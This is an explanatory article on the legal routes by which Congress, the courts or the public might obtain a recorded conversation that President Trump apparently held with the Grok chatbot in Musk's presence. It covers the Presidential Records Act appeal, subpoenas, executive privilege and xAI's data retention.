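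The judges heard the case on 16 October. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that they "hounded" the government's lawyer as they looked for a limit to the president's authority over his work documents. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, also described tough questioning. That is a bad sign for the administration, though judges sometimes press hard on a side they end up supporting.

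No ruling is known as of early December. The losing side could appeal to the Supreme Court, which leans conservative, as Johnson noted for NPR in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

The administration's position is that Trump's papers belong to him, so if it wins the appeal, he could presumably delete the December chat or sell it. If it loses, his staff will still have to comply with the Act, but the order won't bind Trump. For this conversation, the appeal probably matters less than whether anyone on his staff has a copy.

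### The demand and the White House's reply

In their House letter, Raskin and Garcia ask the White House to keep every official prompt that Trump, his staff and his advisers have given to any chatbot, along with the answers. They name ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok (House Judiciary Democrats published the text). This broad scope is sensible, because an aide's routine use of ChatGPT may affect policy more often than the president's conversation with Grok does.

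They also asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 pm on 11 November. According to The Korea Times, they wanted it to cover Trump's use of AI, the limits on entering classified information, how the White House handles the records, and whether outside companies can access them. House Oversight Democrats added that the briefing should cover how the White House monitors prompts and answers.

Raskin and Garcia could learn quite a lot from a briefing, even without seeing a transcript. Staff could tell them whose account Trump used in December, whether a copy of the chats exists, who has it, and whether anyone has asked xAI to keep its own copy. The last question may be the most urgent, because they addressed their letter to Trump, and it doesn't oblige the company to keep anything.

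An unnamed official replied that the White House keeps all the records the law requires. Bates and the Office of Legal Counsel disagree about what the law requires, so an official who agreed with either could say this. The White House could also say it if it had no copy of the chat and believed it never needed one.

An earlier statement was even vaguer. After Senator Adam Schiff and other Democrats complained about the April policy, White House spokesperson Abigail Jackson said it was clear that "important records will be preserved", according to Good Morning America. The Act doesn't let staff keep only the records they consider important. Since late May, though, Bates's order has required staff to follow the Act whatever they think of it, so the more recent reply has some legal backing where they are concerned.

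### How the exchange could come out

Trump or Musk could publish the chat, since either might have it in his account. Trump has already been willing to post private texts from Macron. Neither man needs anyone's permission unless the chat contains something classified. They are probably reluctant because publishing it would confirm the meeting and make the other questions public.

The public is unlikely to get the chat from White House files while Trump is in office. The Act makes him "exclusively responsible" for access to his records until his term ends, so he can preserve the chat and still refuse to release it. Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts were published under the UK's freedom of information law while he was still a minister, but Americans can't use their equivalent law to get a sitting president's records.

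Congress can try to obtain the chat with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The majority party controls a House committee's subpoenas, so Raskin and Garcia, who wrote as the senior members of the minority, could only make a request. A committee chairman with his party's support could subpoena the White House for the chat. Trump could then claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, and the Act does not change that right.

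Trump's claim of privilege would have an unusual weakness, because he held the conversation in front of an outsider and it probably went to a company's servers. Privilege exists mainly to protect frank advice from the president's own advisers, and Musk was a businessman with government contracts to win. Trump could answer that presidents need to consult outsiders too. A court might take years to decide, and he would keep the chat in the meantime.

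A committee could subpoena xAI instead. The company can't claim executive privilege for itself, but Trump could sue to stop it from complying. He did this in the *Mazars* case, after a House committee subpoenaed his financial records from his accountants. The Supreme Court told lower courts to consider whether Congress had a real legislative purpose, whether the demand was no broader than necessary, and how much it burdened the president. The committee issued its subpoena in 2019 and settled with Trump in 2022, after he had left office.

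A request for a few hours of chat from one meeting would be much narrower than that demand for years of financial records. Congress could also name a plausible purpose, such as a law on how officials may use chatbots. But xAI may no longer have the chats. Under its retention terms, it would normally have erased a private or deleted chat from December by late January 2026, unless it kept the chat longer for legal or safety reasons. Staff would also need to know whose account to search.

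Witnesses could testify about the chats even if nobody kept a copy. Musk was there, and so was the official who talked to TIME. The official would lose anonymity and probably their job, and might have to defy a claim of privilege. Musk has no government job to lose, but Trump could try to assert privilege over his testimony too. If a witness refused to appear, the House could hold them in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Even a willing witness would be unlikely to remember how Trump phrased one question in a long conversation a year or more earlier.

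When Trump leaves office in January 2029, the Archivist will take charge of his records, and a congressional committee can then ask for them without waiting for the public release. The House committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol got records from Trump's first White House this way about a year after he left, because President Biden declined to support Trump's claim of privilege and the courts refused to block the release. A future president from Trump's own party might well support such a claim.

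The public can normally request a president's records five years after he leaves office, which for Trump would be January 2034. He could delay access to some of them until January 2041, including material on national defence and foreign policy. He could also restrict confidential advice, but that category covers communications between a president and his advisers, so he might have to argue that Grok was an adviser. Before releasing the chats, the Archivist would have to notify both Trump and the sitting president, who would have at least 60 days to object.

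All of these later routes require the chat to be in the White House's files when Trump leaves office. If it was only ever on his phone, he would have to hand it over himself, because the Act gives the National Archives no power to collect it. Bates thought it was too early to order Trump to comply with the Act after his term, since nobody yet knows what he will do with his records.
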